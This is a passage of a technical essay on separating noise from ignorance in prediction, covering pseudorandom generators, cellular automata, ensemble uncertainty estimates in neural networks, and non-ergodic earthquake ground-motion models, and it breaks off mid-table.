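S_T is the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), the structure that the observer can extract. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the content that the observer can't predict within its time budget. A long record of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity and a lot of time-bounded entropy. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

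A theorem in the same paper applies these measures to pseudorandom generators. The seed fixes the output, so the Shannon entropy of the output is only k bits. For observers limited to polynomial time, however,

n − 2 − nε(k) < H_poly(G(seed)) ≤ n + c

where c is a constant, and the epiplexity is at most c + nε(k). Suppose a generator stretches 256 random bits to a million, and ε(k) is small enough to ignore. An observer without limits faces 256 bits of uncertainty. A polynomial-time observer faces almost exactly a million and finds next to no structure to learn.

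The proof turns any good predictor into a test. Suppose a program P gives a string x a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). P then saves at least t of the n bits it would need for x if it treated each bit as a coin toss. Since P's probabilities add up to one, at most 2^(n−t) strings can be this probable. A string of n fair coin tosses has at most a 2^−t chance of being one of them. Checking whether a string is one of them only requires running P, so the test takes polynomial time, and the generator's output can pass it at most ε(k) more often than coin tosses do. Summing 2^−t + ε(k) over t = 0, 1, …, n − 1 shows that the average saving is less than 2 + nε(k) bits.

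The theorem also covers observers that start with advice prepared in advance, such as the weights of a trained neural network, as long as the advice's length is polynomial in k. So if the generator is secure, training on its other outputs won't help a network of any feasible size.

### Generators that neural networks can predict

Many everyday random-number programs were not designed to be secure, and capable predictors can learn them. The linear congruential generator, an old and simple design, multiplies the last number by a, adds c and keeps the remainder after dividing by a modulus m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, starting from 1, it produces 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0 and so on. Odd and even numbers alternate, although the sequence looks scattered at first.

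*(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on such sequences. The networks learned to predict sequences with unseen values of a and c for a fixed modulus as large as 2³² (about 4.3 billion), and sequences with unseen moduli up to 2¹⁶. They did so by learning to factorise the modulus and represent numbers digit by digit.

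In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained transformers with up to 50 million parameters on permuted congruential generators, a widely used family that scrambles its hidden state before releasing each number. The transformers predicted unseen sequences with moduli up to 2²², in tasks beyond any published classical attack. The number of earlier outputs needed for near-perfect prediction grew with the square root of the modulus. If that pattern continued, a modulus of 2⁶⁴ would require about two million times as many outputs as 2²². These results show apparent noise turning into learnable structure, as the argument's third premise requires, but not that full-sized versions of such generators would be easy to predict.

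### Experiments with cellular automata and chaos

Finzi and colleagues looked for the same effect in elementary cellular automata. An automaton of this type is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. The researchers trained transformers of many sizes to look at a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later, and estimated both measures for a test set of 100 million tokens. The starting row completely determines the final one, so the Shannon entropy of the answer, given the question, is zero for every rule. The networks nevertheless had very different experiences with the three rules in the study:

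| Rule | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (periodic) | quickly reaches the optimum | low | low |
| 30 (chaotic) | makes no progress | maximal | close to zero |
| 54 (complex) | keeps falling with more computation | medium | high |

Rule 54 best fits the argument about capability, because larger computing budgets gradually turned noise into structure. Finzi and colleagues attribute the result for rule 30 to its output being intractable to predict with limited computation. That seems too strong, because an ordinary program that knows the rule needs only 48 × 64 = 3,072 table look-ups. The formal definition of time-bounded entropy allows any program within the time limit, so the entropy of this task should be close to zero even on a modest budget. Finzi and colleagues searched only among trained neural networks for their estimates, so the result for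 rule 30 shows what those networks failed to learn, not that the budget was too small.

Other experiments in the paper support this reading. Transformers learned rule 30 when they had to predict only a few steps ahead. In one eight-step test, they reached the Shannon limit when predicting forward but fell short of it when reconstructing the earlier row from the later one. Researchers believe that rule 30 is hard to run backwards, which would mean that the gap comes from the difficulty of the computation.

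In another test, networks had to predict a row of 32 cells four steps ahead with up to five of the starting cells hidden. The loss settled at one bit per hidden cell, the uncertainty that remains for any observer who can't see those cells. But the computation needed to reach this loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if the networks were trying every possible combination.

How an agent uses its computation also matters. In another experiment with rule 54, some models had to predict the row 64 steps ahead directly, while others first wrote out some of the rows in between, much as a language model writes out its reasoning. Writing out only a few rows didn't help. Models that wrote out every fourth row did worse than the direct models on small budgets, but above a certain budget they suddenly did better. They had probably learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly, while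 the direct models relied on a growing number of rules of thumb about moving patterns and their collisions.

Chaos produces apparent noise too. In the Lorenz system, a set of three simple equations, small differences between two starting points grow exponentially. With each "Lyapunov time" that passes, about 1.44 bits of what an observer knew about the start become useless. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict the system's state 30 Lyapunov times ahead, with both the starting state and the prediction given to 10 bits of precision. About 43 bits of knowledge about the start are lost over that period, and the model did almost exactly as well when it didn't see the starting state. It still learned how often the system visits each region, so it could make useful statistical forecasts.

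Apparent noise in a chaotic system can come from limits on observation as well as on computation. If an agent has measured the initial state to only 10 bits, no amount of computation can supply the missing precision. If it knows the initial state exactly, it can calculate later states, provided that its arithmetic is precise enough. Each further bit of precision extends the forecast by only about 0.7 Lyapunov times.

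### Does more computing time always reduce the noise?

Finzi and colleagues prove that a larger time budget can't increase S_T + H_T, the total length of the message, but they don't prove this for H_T alone. Suppose the best program on a small budget is 500 bits long and leaves 100 bits unpredicted, for a total of 600. A larger budget might allow a slower program that is 50 bits long and leaves 200 bits unpredicted. The total falls to 250, so the slower program becomes the best one, and the time-bounded entropy H_T doubles.

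An agent that only wants good predictions could keep the longer program, so extra time need not make it predict worse. V-entropy guarantees this because it counts only the loss and ignores the program's length. The noise measured by time-bounded entropy typically falls as computation increases, but this is not guaranteed. Finzi and colleagues derive the trend from assumptions about neural networks, such as that larger models learn more from each example and that repeated increases in size bring diminishing gains. They warn that these assumptions may fail where performance jumps suddenly, as in the experiment with rule 54.

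The trend can also be slow. Finzi and colleagues use published figures for language models to calculate that, when computation (T) is scarce, the entropy above its assumed floor falls roughly as T^−0.07. At that rate, ten times as much computation removes only about 15% of the excess.

### Noise that feasible computation may never remove

Pseudorandom generators seem to offer noise that would remain unpredictable despite almost any realistic growth in capability, but nobody has proved that such generators exist. They exist only if one-way functions do, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Modern cryptography assumes that these functions exist. If they don't, then for every supposed generator, some feasible algorithm can find structure in its output that distinguishes it from coin tosses.

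If they do exist, feasible gains in computing power make very little difference. The obvious way to predict a generator is to try every seed until one reproduces the output so far, and each extra bit in the seed doubles the work. A seed of 40 bits has about a trillion possible values, which computers can search. A seed of 256 bits has about 10⁷⁷. A machine a billion times faster than today's would make up for only about 30 of those bits. (The theorem describes how the difficulty grows with the length of the seed, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular length is safe.)

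The agent would also see no gradual progress. With rule 54, each increase in computation made the data look a little less random. But an agent that has done half the work needed to find a secure generator's seed will usually still predict the next bit no better than chance. The noise it sees stays at nearly one bit per bit of output until it finds the seed or gets it from someone who has it.

It is less clear how much of the noise in ordinary data is of this kind. Finzi and colleagues estimated both measures for web text, chess games and small images, using models with up to 160 million parameters. Learnable structure made up a tiny fraction of the information in each. For the images, more than 99% of the information was random to these models, mostly in the exact values of the pixels. Finzi and colleagues suggest that much simpler programs might account for such data if given vastly more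 computation, for example by simulating the physics that produced it. They add that this is probably more computation than any physically possible observer could perform.

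## Noise depends on which data the agent can gather

A machine has a lamp and two buttons. The left button turns the lamp on half the time, at random. The right button either always turns the lamp on or always leaves it off, depending on how the factory wired the machine. An agent has watched thousands of presses of the left button and none of the right, and must predict what the right button will do. It can't do better than 50%, and watching a million more presses of the left button won't help. Seeing the right button pressed once would be enough to predict every later press of it.

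So whether the agent can reduce its uncertainty depends on which button it may press. Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that more data can remove, but this definition doesn't specify which data.

### Young's construction

The machine is a plain version of a construction by Young. Write X for the button (0 for left, 1 for right), Y for the lamp and J for the hidden wiring, a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The construction then has four parts:

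1. All the training data D come from X = 0.
2. At X = 0, Y is a fair coin toss whatever the value of J.
3. At X = 1, Y equals J.
4. The agent must predict Y*, the result at X = 1.

The training data look the same whether J is 0 or 1, so no amount of them carries any information about J. With J in the place of the unknown parameters, the standard decomposition gives

H(Y* | D) = H(Y* | J, D) + I(J; Y* | D)

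The left side is one bit. The aleatoric term is zero, because anyone who knows the wiring can predict the lamp. The epistemic term is therefore one bit. It stays there however large D becomes, but a single observation at X = 1 would reduce it to zero.

Young makes the missing condition explicit with an acquisition class, which is a set of plans for collecting further data, including the plan of collecting none. The epistemic uncertainty that a class A can't remove is

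EU(A) = inf over plans in A of E[ I(J; Y* | D, Z) ]

where Z is whatever data the plan collects. For the class "press the left button as often as you like", EU(A) is one bit. For the class "press either button", it is zero. Adding plans to a class can never increase EU(A).

This gives three kinds of uncertainty instead of two:

| Kind | What removes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing, even if the agent knows J | The next result of the left button |
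| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data from the same source | How often the left button lights the lamp, if the agent doesn't yet know that it is fair |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Data from a different source | The result of the right button |

Young then proves that no division of uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts can satisfy both a common measure of epistemic uncertainty and a common definition of it. Researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by the mutual-information term, and they define it as the part that vanishes with more training data. In Young's construction, the mutual-information term is the whole bit and the aleatoric term is zero. But more training data removes none of that bit, so by the definition all of it must be aleatoric.

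Young accepts that reading "reducible" as "reducible in principle by some data or other" avoids the contradiction, but points out that reducibility then depends on the acquisition class. Working systems also tend to take the definition literally. Many respond to high epistemic uncertainty by requesting more samples from the usual source, and researchers often validate an estimator by showing that its output shrinks as the dataset grows. An engineer can't tell from a single epistemic number whether to collect more data or different data.

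Young shows that training data with rare presses of the right button are nearly as bad as data with none, a case that may look contrived. Suppose the right button follows its wiring only 90% of the time. The epistemic part is then 0.53 bits, or 0.3681 nats (the unit based on natural logarithms; one bit is 0.693 nats). Ten presses of the right button would bring it below 0.01 nats. But if only one training example in a million is such a press, at least a quarter of the epistemic part remains after 780,000 examples, because by then the agent can expect to have seen less than one press.

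### A sensor that turns noise into ignorance

New data can also increase the epistemic part. In the hallway from the previous section, the light is on when exactly one of two switches is up. Suppose an agent wants to predict switch B and can see neither the switches nor the light. Knowing switch A wouldn't help, so the agent's one bit of uncertainty about B is all aleatoric with respect to A. A sensor that shows the light would leave the agent's odds for B at 50%. But the agent could then work out B exactly if it learned the position of switch A, so the whole bit would now be epistemic.

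Young gives this example in abstract form, along with a general formula for how much an observation Z lowers the epistemic part on average:

fall = I(J; Z | D) − I(J; Z | Y*, D)

The first term is the information Z gives about the hidden variable J. The second is the information Z would give about J to someone who already knew the answer, Y*. In the hallway example, J is switch A, Y* is switch B and Z is the light. The light alone gives no information about A, but it gives one bit to someone who knows B, so the "fall" is minus one bit.

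Young ran a simulation with two hypotheses about a curve. The hypotheses agreed inside the training region and differed outside it. As the number of training points grew from 2 to 32, the epistemic term at a point outside the region rose from 0.01154 to 0.01446 nats. Only the epistemic term got worse, although Young calls such data harmful. Extra information never raises total entropy on average, so the aleatoric term must have fallen by at least as much as the epistemic term rose.

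So, for the argument about caution, a fall in noise doesn't always improve predictions. The new sensor cuts the noise in switch B from one bit to zero, but the agent is no better at predicting the switch.

### The data an agent will actually collect

Young's measure looks for the best plan in a class, but an agent may not follow the best plan. Bickford Smith and colleagues, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, define the split by what the agent would really do. Write h₀ for its uncertainty now and h∞ for its uncertainty after it has collected unlimited data in its usual way:

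h₀ = ( h₀ − E[h∞] ) + E[h∞]

The bracket is the reducible part and the last term is the irreducible part. Neither has a value without a specified loss, learning method and policy for acquiring data. The loss determines how uncertainty is measured. The learning method matters because an additive model can never learn the rule for the hallway light, however much data it has. The policy matters because an agent that could press the right button but never does keeps its whole bit of uncertainty, which is irreducible under this definition.

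An agent should end up with the same predictions under any data-gathering policy that samples densely from all possible inputs, provided its model contains the truth and it updates its beliefs exactly by the rules of probability. Bickford Smith and colleagues call these requirements very strict, and any error in the model or the updating makes the predictions depend on the policy again. Since no real agent has unlimited data, they recommend instead estimating how much the next batch of data would help.

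### A chatbot that may ask

The release date in the Harry Potter question from an earlier section depends on a country that the user hasn't named. Whether this ambiguity is noise depends on the acquisition class. The chatbot can't learn which country this user means from more training on other people's questions, so if that is the only data it can get, the ambiguity is noise. If it may also ask the user, one question can remove the ambiguity.

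Kirchhof and colleagues trace this idea back to engineering. An uncertainty counts as reducible until the agent decides to stop asking questions, and then as aleatoric until the agent thinks of another useful question. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a well-known set of Google queries were ambiguous. Asking the user won't always resolve the ambiguity, because users may not know the answer or may give up if the chatbot asks too much.

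The chatbot must also notice the ambiguity. Several methods list the possible readings of a question, have the model answer each, and treat differences between the answers as aleatoric uncertainty. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) shows how gaps in the model's knowledge can distort this estimate. If a model knows only the American release date, it may give that date for every country, and the ambiguity disappears from the estimate. If it answers two wordings of the same reading differently, the estimate shows ambiguity where there is none. In the paper's tests, the correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates reached about 0.5 in some settings.

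Nahum and colleagues instead measure the entropy of the readings themselves, without generating answers. This took much less computation and was slightly better at detecting ambiguous questions. It scored 63.3, compared with 60.9 for the best older method, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100. Both scores are low, but the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

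In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in general uncertainty scores. They wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single correct answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one with essential context removed. They tested how well 16 methods identified the answers that five models should have withheld. All 16 did worse when the questions with missing context were mixed in. The method that did best on clear questions fell from 0.64 to 0.43, on a scale where random rejection scores 0 and ideal rejection scores 1.

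### Can an agent measure its own noise?

An agent that knew how much of its uncertainty was irreducible could stop collecting data at the right time. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) explain in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* why the agent can't learn this from ordinary data. Suppose a model looks at X-rays and gives a large group of patients a 50% chance of needing a cast. Perhaps every scan in the group is ambiguous, and doctors would disagree about each one. Or perhaps half the scans clearly call for a cast and half clearly don't, but the model can't distinguish them. If each scan is labeled by only one doctor, half the labels will be "cast" in either case.

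The agent can tell the difference if it has two independent labels per scan. If p is the chance that a doctor recommends a cast for a given scan, two doctors disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single label. The average noise is therefore half the rate of disagreement. Doctors disagree half the time if all the scans are ambiguous, so the noise is 0.25, and never if all the scans are clear, so the noise is zero.

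Ahdritz and colleagues extend this to a guarantee that an agent's estimate of its noise is correct on average over the cases that receive the same prediction. But the guarantee requires repeated labels for the same case, and some outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, happen only once. An agent may therefore need a new way of gathering data to find out how much of its uncertainty is noise. Even then, it learns only how much noise remains given the scan, and another type of examination might reduce that noise.

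Most working systems use a substitute that takes less computation. They train an ensemble of networks from different random starting points, count their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty and label the rest aleatoric. But *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that this disagreement comes only from randomness in the training procedure.

Young tested such ensembles on the version of the construction in which the right button follows its wiring 90% of the time. The true epistemic value was 0.3681 nats throughout. Ensembles of eight small networks estimated it at 0.231 nats on average near the start of training and at 0.00035 nats after 3,000 times as much training. The networks learned from many simulated problems, across which a forecast of 50% gives the lowest log loss, so every network moved towards 50% and their disagreement almost vanished. To represent the agent's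 ignorance faithfully, half the networks in an ensemble would have had to forecast 10% and the other half 90%.

The total was still 0.69 nats, so the trained ensembles attributed almost all of it to noise. The true noise was only 0.33 nats, and the rest was uncertainty about the wiring.

Disagreement can also be too high. Young analysed linear models with more adjustable weights than data points, where many different settings fit the data perfectly. Each model keeps part of its random starting point, so doubling the spread of the starting weights quadruples the reported variance, regardless of what the agent knows. Ordinary ensembles probably fall between these extremes.

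The high rank correlations between the two estimates, mentioned in the first section, come from larger experiments in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024). On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the lowest correlation was 0.78. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues calculate that this rarity explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

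They had more success with two separate tools: a measure of how far an image lay from the training data, and the uncertainty of an ordinary network. The correlation between the two was only 0.15. However, they had tuned the distance measure on the same type of distorted image that they used to test it, and its advantage disappeared when they made the distortions stronger.

Bickford Smith and colleagues attribute the high correlations to inaccurate estimates from limited data. They note that in some published experiments with little data, assuming no noise at all would apparently have predicted the eventual fall in uncertainty better than the standard epistemic estimate did.

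### What happens in larger models

The estimates also change with the size of the model. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) trained 24 image-recognition networks, averaged their forecasts within groups, and measured the disagreement between groups. The groupings ranged from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, the epistemic estimate collapsed, because the average forecast of many networks varies less than the forecast of a single network.

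Every grouping averaged the same 24 networks, so the overall forecast and its total uncertainty stayed the same. When the epistemic estimate fell, the aleatoric estimate must therefore have risen by the same amount. This increased the measured noise even though the data, the networks and their predictions had not changed.

Kirsch suspects that a large network acts like an ensemble by averaging over many internal parts. In ensembles of simple networks trained to read handwritten digits, disagreement fell as the networks became wider, although accuracy hardly changed. Kirsch recovered much of the lost disagreement by cutting one wide network into ten smaller ones, but acknowledges that this fits the hypothesis without proving it. Lower disagreement didn't always make the uncertainty estimates less useful, since wider networks were slightly better at recognising unfamiliar images.

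Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in language models. They divide a typical model's avoidable loss into two parts:

average member's loss − floor = (average member's loss − ensemble's loss) + (ensemble's loss − floor)

The floor is the loss of the best possible predictor of the text. The first bracket is the gain from pooling the members' forecasts, which depends on how much they disagree. The second bracket contains the errors that remain after pooling, including those that all members share. Disagreement within the ensemble can't reveal these shared errors.

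Both parts shrank as the models grew. In the fitted trends, ten times as many parameters reduced the disagreement by 17–37%, depending on the model family, and the remaining errors by 32–53%. Less disagreement in a larger model therefore doesn't necessarily mean a worse estimate, because there is also less ignorance to detect. Disagreement appears to reveal a larger share of the ignorance as models grow, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had to estimate the floor, and with some estimates the increase is small.

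They also found that training one network halfway and then splitting it into several copies loses about 63% of the disagreement that separately trained networks would show. Developers who want an uncertainty estimate will be tempted to use such copies, because training several large language models from scratch is expensive.

### Setting caution by the estimates

If a designer tied an agent's caution to ensemble disagreement, the agent in Young's experiment would hold back early in training and stop holding back later, although it had learned nothing about how any particular machine's right button was wired. If the designer tied caution to estimated noise instead, the agent would keep holding back, but it would treat its ignorance as permanent and see no reason to press the right button. Caution tied to noise can also disappear too easily. In the hallway, it would disappear when the agent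 got the light sensor, although the agent's forecast for switch B was still 50%.

Total uncertainty is a better basis for caution in these examples. It stayed at one bit in the hallway example, and Young's trained ensembles estimated it correctly even though they got the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty wrong.

The total uncertainty can be wrong too, and Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that a model's uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign of whether to trust the model. (A later section discusses the consequences of overconfident probabilities.) Designers can catch some errors in the total by comparing forecasts with outcomes, but this calibration check doesn't test the split between noise and ignorance. An agent that forecasts 50% for the right button would pass across many randomly wired machines, because the predicted outcome occurs half the time. Someone has to press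 the right button more than once on the same machine to find out that the agent's apparent noise was ignorance.

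## Earthquake shaking: a field that reclassified its noise

The engineers of a dam or a nuclear plant need to know how hard the ground may shake in earthquakes that haven't happened yet. For this they use a ground-motion model, a formula that seismologists fit to recordings of past earthquakes:

ln Y = f(M, R, S) + ε

Y is the strength of the shaking, M the magnitude, R the distance and S the stiffness of the ground. The function f gives the logarithm of the median shaking, and ε is the scatter of recordings around it, with standard deviation σ. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, a σ of 0.65 means that about two-thirds of recordings fall within a factor of 1.9 of the median.

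This scatter sets the safety margin. Suppose a structure must withstand the shaking that only 1% of such earthquakes exceed. On a bell curve, that level lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so engineers must design for e^(2.33σ) times the median. That is about 4.5 times the median when σ = 0.65 and about 2.5 times when σ = 0.39. Cutting the noise by 40% therefore nearly halves the design level, if the median stays the same.

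### The ergodic assumption

Few sites have recorded many strong earthquakes, so seismologists have traditionally combined recordings from similar geological settings around the world. They treated differences between places as random scatter that could occur at any one place, which they call the ergodic assumption. A process is ergodic if its values across many places at one time have the same distribution as its values at one place over a long time.

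*Non-ergodic Ground Motion Models for Site Specific Seismic Hazard Assessment*, a 2025 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains the ergodic assumption by analogy with men's heights. Suppose the median height worldwide is 175 cm, with a standard deviation of 20 cm. An ergodic model applies these figures everywhere. But on a small island with 25 men, the median might be 155 cm and the standard deviation 10 cm. A model for the island would have a lower median and less scatter, but its median would be less certain because it is based on only 25 men.

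Shaking varies between places for physical reasons. The rock under one town may amplify waves every time, and the crust between a fault and a city may always weaken them. An ergodic model averages over such effects and treats differences from the average as noise. According to the IAEA guide, σ in global models has settled at about 0.5 to 0.75.

### Splitting the scatter

A non-ergodic model gives the repeatable effects their own terms:

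ln Y = f(M, R, S) + source + path + site + remainder

The source term describes how earthquakes in one location differ from the average. The path term describes how the crust between that location and the site changes the waves, and the site term how the local ground does. If the terms are independent, their variances add up, as in the law of total variance:

σ²(total) = σ²(source) + σ²(path) + σ²(site) + σ²(remainder)

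The IAEA guide includes an example for peak acceleration. The last column, calculated from its figures and rounded, shows how much of the variance each term explains:

| Component | Standard deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.254 | 16% |
| Path | 0.401 | 40% |
| Site | 0.259 | 17% |
| Remainder | 0.337 | 28% |
| Total | 0.637 | 100% |

Nearly three-quarters of what the ergodic model treats as noise is repeatable in this example.

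Other regions show similar reductions. *Overview and Introduction to Development of Non-Ergodic Earthquake Ground-Motion Models* (Lavrentiadis, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2011 study of Taiwan by Lin and co-authors, in which the three terms cut the aleatory standard deviation by about 40%. Path effects contributed most. *A Non-ergodic Effective Amplitude Ground-Motion Model for California* (Lavrentiadis, Abrahamson and Kuehn, 2021) found a reduction of 30–40%, using 8,916 recordings of 188 earthquakes. A companion paper, *A Non-ergodic Spectral Acceleration Ground Motion Model for California* (Lavrentiadis and Abrahamson, 2021), found a reduction of 30–35% using a measure closer to what buildings experience.

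There are too few recordings to estimate each local term separately. Lavrentiadis and colleagues calculate that a grid of 5-kilometre squares over California has about 20,000 points. A model with a source, path and site term for each point would need 60,000 numbers, but the available datasets contain at most about 10,000 recordings. Seismologists therefore assume that nearby places have similar terms. They then need to estimate only about ten numbers directly, which control how large the local effects are and how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Near stations and past earthquakes, the recordings determine the local terms quite well. Elsewhere, the estimated terms stay close to zero and their uncertainty is large.

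The noise fell because seismologists had many more recordings and models that could represent the effects of location. They didn't need a new kind of sensor, since they had always known where their stations were.

### Before and after local data arrive

Adding the new terms doesn't by itself improve the forecast for a site without recordings. Lavrentiadis and colleagues stress that the total aleatory and epistemic uncertainty should stay about the same, because the amount of information hasn't changed. The only difference is whether the model treats an effect as random or as repeatable but unknown. They recommend checking that the totals match, so that the model neither overstates nor understates the uncertainty.

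Take an ergodic σ of 0.65 and suppose that 0.39 remains after the repeatable terms are removed. Since 0.65² = 0.39² + 0.52², the uncertainty about the repeatable terms must have a standard deviation of 0.52. The table shows how the design level changes as data arrive. (It ignores the ergodic model's own epistemic uncertainty, which is small.)

| Situation | Aleatory | Epistemic | Total | Design level, as a multiple of the median |
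|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergodic model | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | 4.5 |
| Non-ergodic model, no local data | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 4.5 |
| Some local data | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 3.0 |
| Local terms known exactly | 0.39 | 0 | 0.39 | 2.5 |

The aleatory part falls as soon as the seismologist changes the model, but the margin should fall only once local recordings are available. An engineer who based the margin on the aleatory part alone would reduce it from 4.5 to 2.5 times the median without learning anything about the site.

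In California, the missing data are mostly in remote areas. Stations are concentrated around Los Angeles, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area, and epistemic uncertainty is much higher in places such as the sparsely populated north-east of the state.

Local data can also move the median. If they show that a site typically shakes 1.83 times as hard as the global model predicts, the new design level is 2.5 × 1.83, or about 4.5 times the old median. The higher median then cancels out the smaller margin. The IAEA guide describes a simulation with shifts of this size. At one site in the Los Angeles region, path effects alone multiplied the shaking by 0.55 to 1.8, depending on where the earthquake started.

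### Estimates of hazard and damage

Analysts assess a site by combining a ground-motion model with the rates of different earthquakes. This produces a hazard curve, which shows how often shaking is likely to exceed each level. The hazard curve depends heavily on σ at levels the site reaches only once in thousands of years, because most of the risk at those levels comes from unusually strong shaking in the upper tail of the bell curve. Critical facilities are designed for such rare events, so a change in σ affects them most.

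Abrahamson, Al Atik and Bozorgnia (2020), in *Use of Non-Ergodic Ground-Motion Models for the National Hazard Maps*, reported trial calculations for California in which non-ergodic models reduced σ, the noise term, by about 40% at all sites. But the shaking with a return period of 2,500 years went up at some sites and down at others, by as much as a factor of two. Where it went up, more caution was needed even though the noise was smaller.

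A simulation of the Los Angeles power grid separates the effects of the median and the scatter. Zhao, Lavrentiadis and Asimaki (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process for Learning Non-Ergodic Ground Motion Model from Physics-Based Simulations*, estimated how many people would lose power in a magnitude 6.7 earthquake on the Puente Hills fault. They compared three models with a close approximation to a detailed physical simulation:

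- The ergodic model substantially underestimated the outages because it missed how the deep basin under the city amplifies shaking.
- When they corrected its median but kept its old scatter, it substantially overestimated them.
- The non-ergodic model, with local terms and less scatter, closely matched the simulation.

The large scatter was therefore too cautious for a model with the right median, but it didn't make up for the ergodic model's low median. The grid was synthetic, so the result isn't a forecast for the real grid.

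Engineers have begun to use such models for real facilities. In 2022, the IAEA updated its safety guide on seismic hazards to accept them for nuclear sites. Its 2025 publication describes how to build and apply them, and includes a hazard assessment for the planned Krško 2 plant in Slovenia that uses a fully non-ergodic model. It calls the practice relatively new and warns that the epistemic uncertainties will often be large at first. Where there are no local data, it tells analysts to run an ergodic model as well and check that both give the same average hazard.

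### How much noise remains

Recorded earthquakes never repeat exactly, so it is hard to tell how much of the unexplained variation in shaking is random. Simulations can repeat an earthquake, and Zhao and colleagues used more than 200 million simulated recordings from southern California, with an average of 84 versions of each earthquake. In every version of a given earthquake, the same section of fault broke with the same magnitude, but the slip along the fault varied at random.

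They trained their model on half of the earthquakes and 80% of the sites. For new earthquakes, it reduced the typical prediction error from 0.66 to 0.41 at sites it had trained on and to 0.45 at new ones. The random differences between versions of the same earthquake set a floor of about 0.34 on the error. A model trained on about a tenth as many earthquakes had an error of 0.46 at new sites, so more data of the same kind made little difference.

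Some of the remaining noise came from the model itself. Zhao and colleagues distinguish the variation between versions of one earthquake from a "secondary" aleatory part, which is model bias caused by what their model can't represent. A perfect model would remove this secondary part, which they estimate made up about 43% of the variance they labelled aleatory.

Even the floor of 0.34 depends on what the analyst knows. Once stations have recorded an earthquake, their readings show whether it was unusually strong overall, and the floor for nearby places without stations falls to about 0.26. These readings help with estimating damage after an earthquake but come too late for designing a building.

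A more flexible type of model hasn't yet been shown to reduce the remaining scatter. In *Modeling Non-Ergodic Path Effects Using Conditional Generative Model for Fourier Amplitude Spectra*, Lacour, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict path effects in the San Francisco Bay Area. They note that earlier models in several regions all left a scatter of about 0.40 around the path effects. But they tuned their network to reproduce that figure, so its scatter of 0.40 isn't independent evidence that the noise is irreducible.

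The IAEA guide divides aleatory variability into effects that modellers could include but chose not to, effects that are currently impractical to model, and randomness from chaotic or quantum processes that is impossible to model. It assumes that this randomness is negligible compared with the rest.

### When the same fault breaks again

Reclassifying noise leaves the uncertainty about a single earthquake unchanged, but it can change the risk from several. Suppose a site has a 1% chance of shaking beyond its design level in each earthquake, and 50 earthquakes occur. If the scatter is independent each time, the chance that at least one exceeds the design level is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If the shaking is identical every time but unknown in advance, the chance is still 1%, but if one earthquake exceeds the design level, all 50 do. The expected number of exceedances is 0.5 in both cases.

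Anderson and Brune, in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, used a similar thought experiment to criticise the ergodic assumption. They imagined a fault 15 kilometres from a site that repeatedly produces an identical magnitude 8 earthquake. The usual method gave a 10% chance that peak acceleration would exceed about 1.6 g (1.6 times the acceleration of gravity) at least once in 50 earthquakes. When they treated the shaking as repeatable, the level with the same 10% chance of being exceeded fell to about 0.87 g.

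Anderson and Brune had physical evidence that the usual estimates might be too high. Near the San Andreas fault in southern California, some precariously balanced rocks have stood for around 10,000 years, through many large earthquakes. Brune estimated that shaking of 0.3 to 0.5 g could topple one that stands 15 kilometres from the fault. Yet hazard maps gave values of 1.2 to 1.6 g close to faults for a return period of about 2,500 years. Anderson and Brune acknowledged other explanations: the toppling estimates could be wrong, the average shaking there could be weaker than models predict, or the rocks could have survived by chance.

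Anderson and Brune also suggested that the true aleatory standard deviation for large earthquakes might be below 0.15. Later estimates of the remainder, such as the 0.337 in the IAEA's example, are much higher, although they rely heavily on smaller earthquakes. The ergodic assumption appears to have inflated estimates of the noise, but by less than Anderson and Brune thought.

### Average hazard and percentile hazard

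In 1997, a US National Research Council panel examined whether analysts need to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. It was reviewing a report by the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which had recommended separating them rigorously. The panel's analysis appears in the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*.

The panel found that the classification depends on the chosen model. In the eastern United States, for instance, an analyst can treat earthquakes as striking at random across a region or model individual faults whose locations are unknown. The two models give about the same total uncertainty and average hazard, but the one with unknown faults has far more epistemic uncertainty.

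This matters because of how analysts present epistemic uncertainty. They calculate a hazard curve for each plausible set of assumptions, then report the mean of the curves or a percentile, such as the median curve. The site with a σ of 0.65 shows the difference. Here is the chance that one earthquake exceeds the old design level of 4.5 times the median, before any local data arrive:

| Measure of hazard | Ergodic model | Non-ergodic model |
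|---|---|---|
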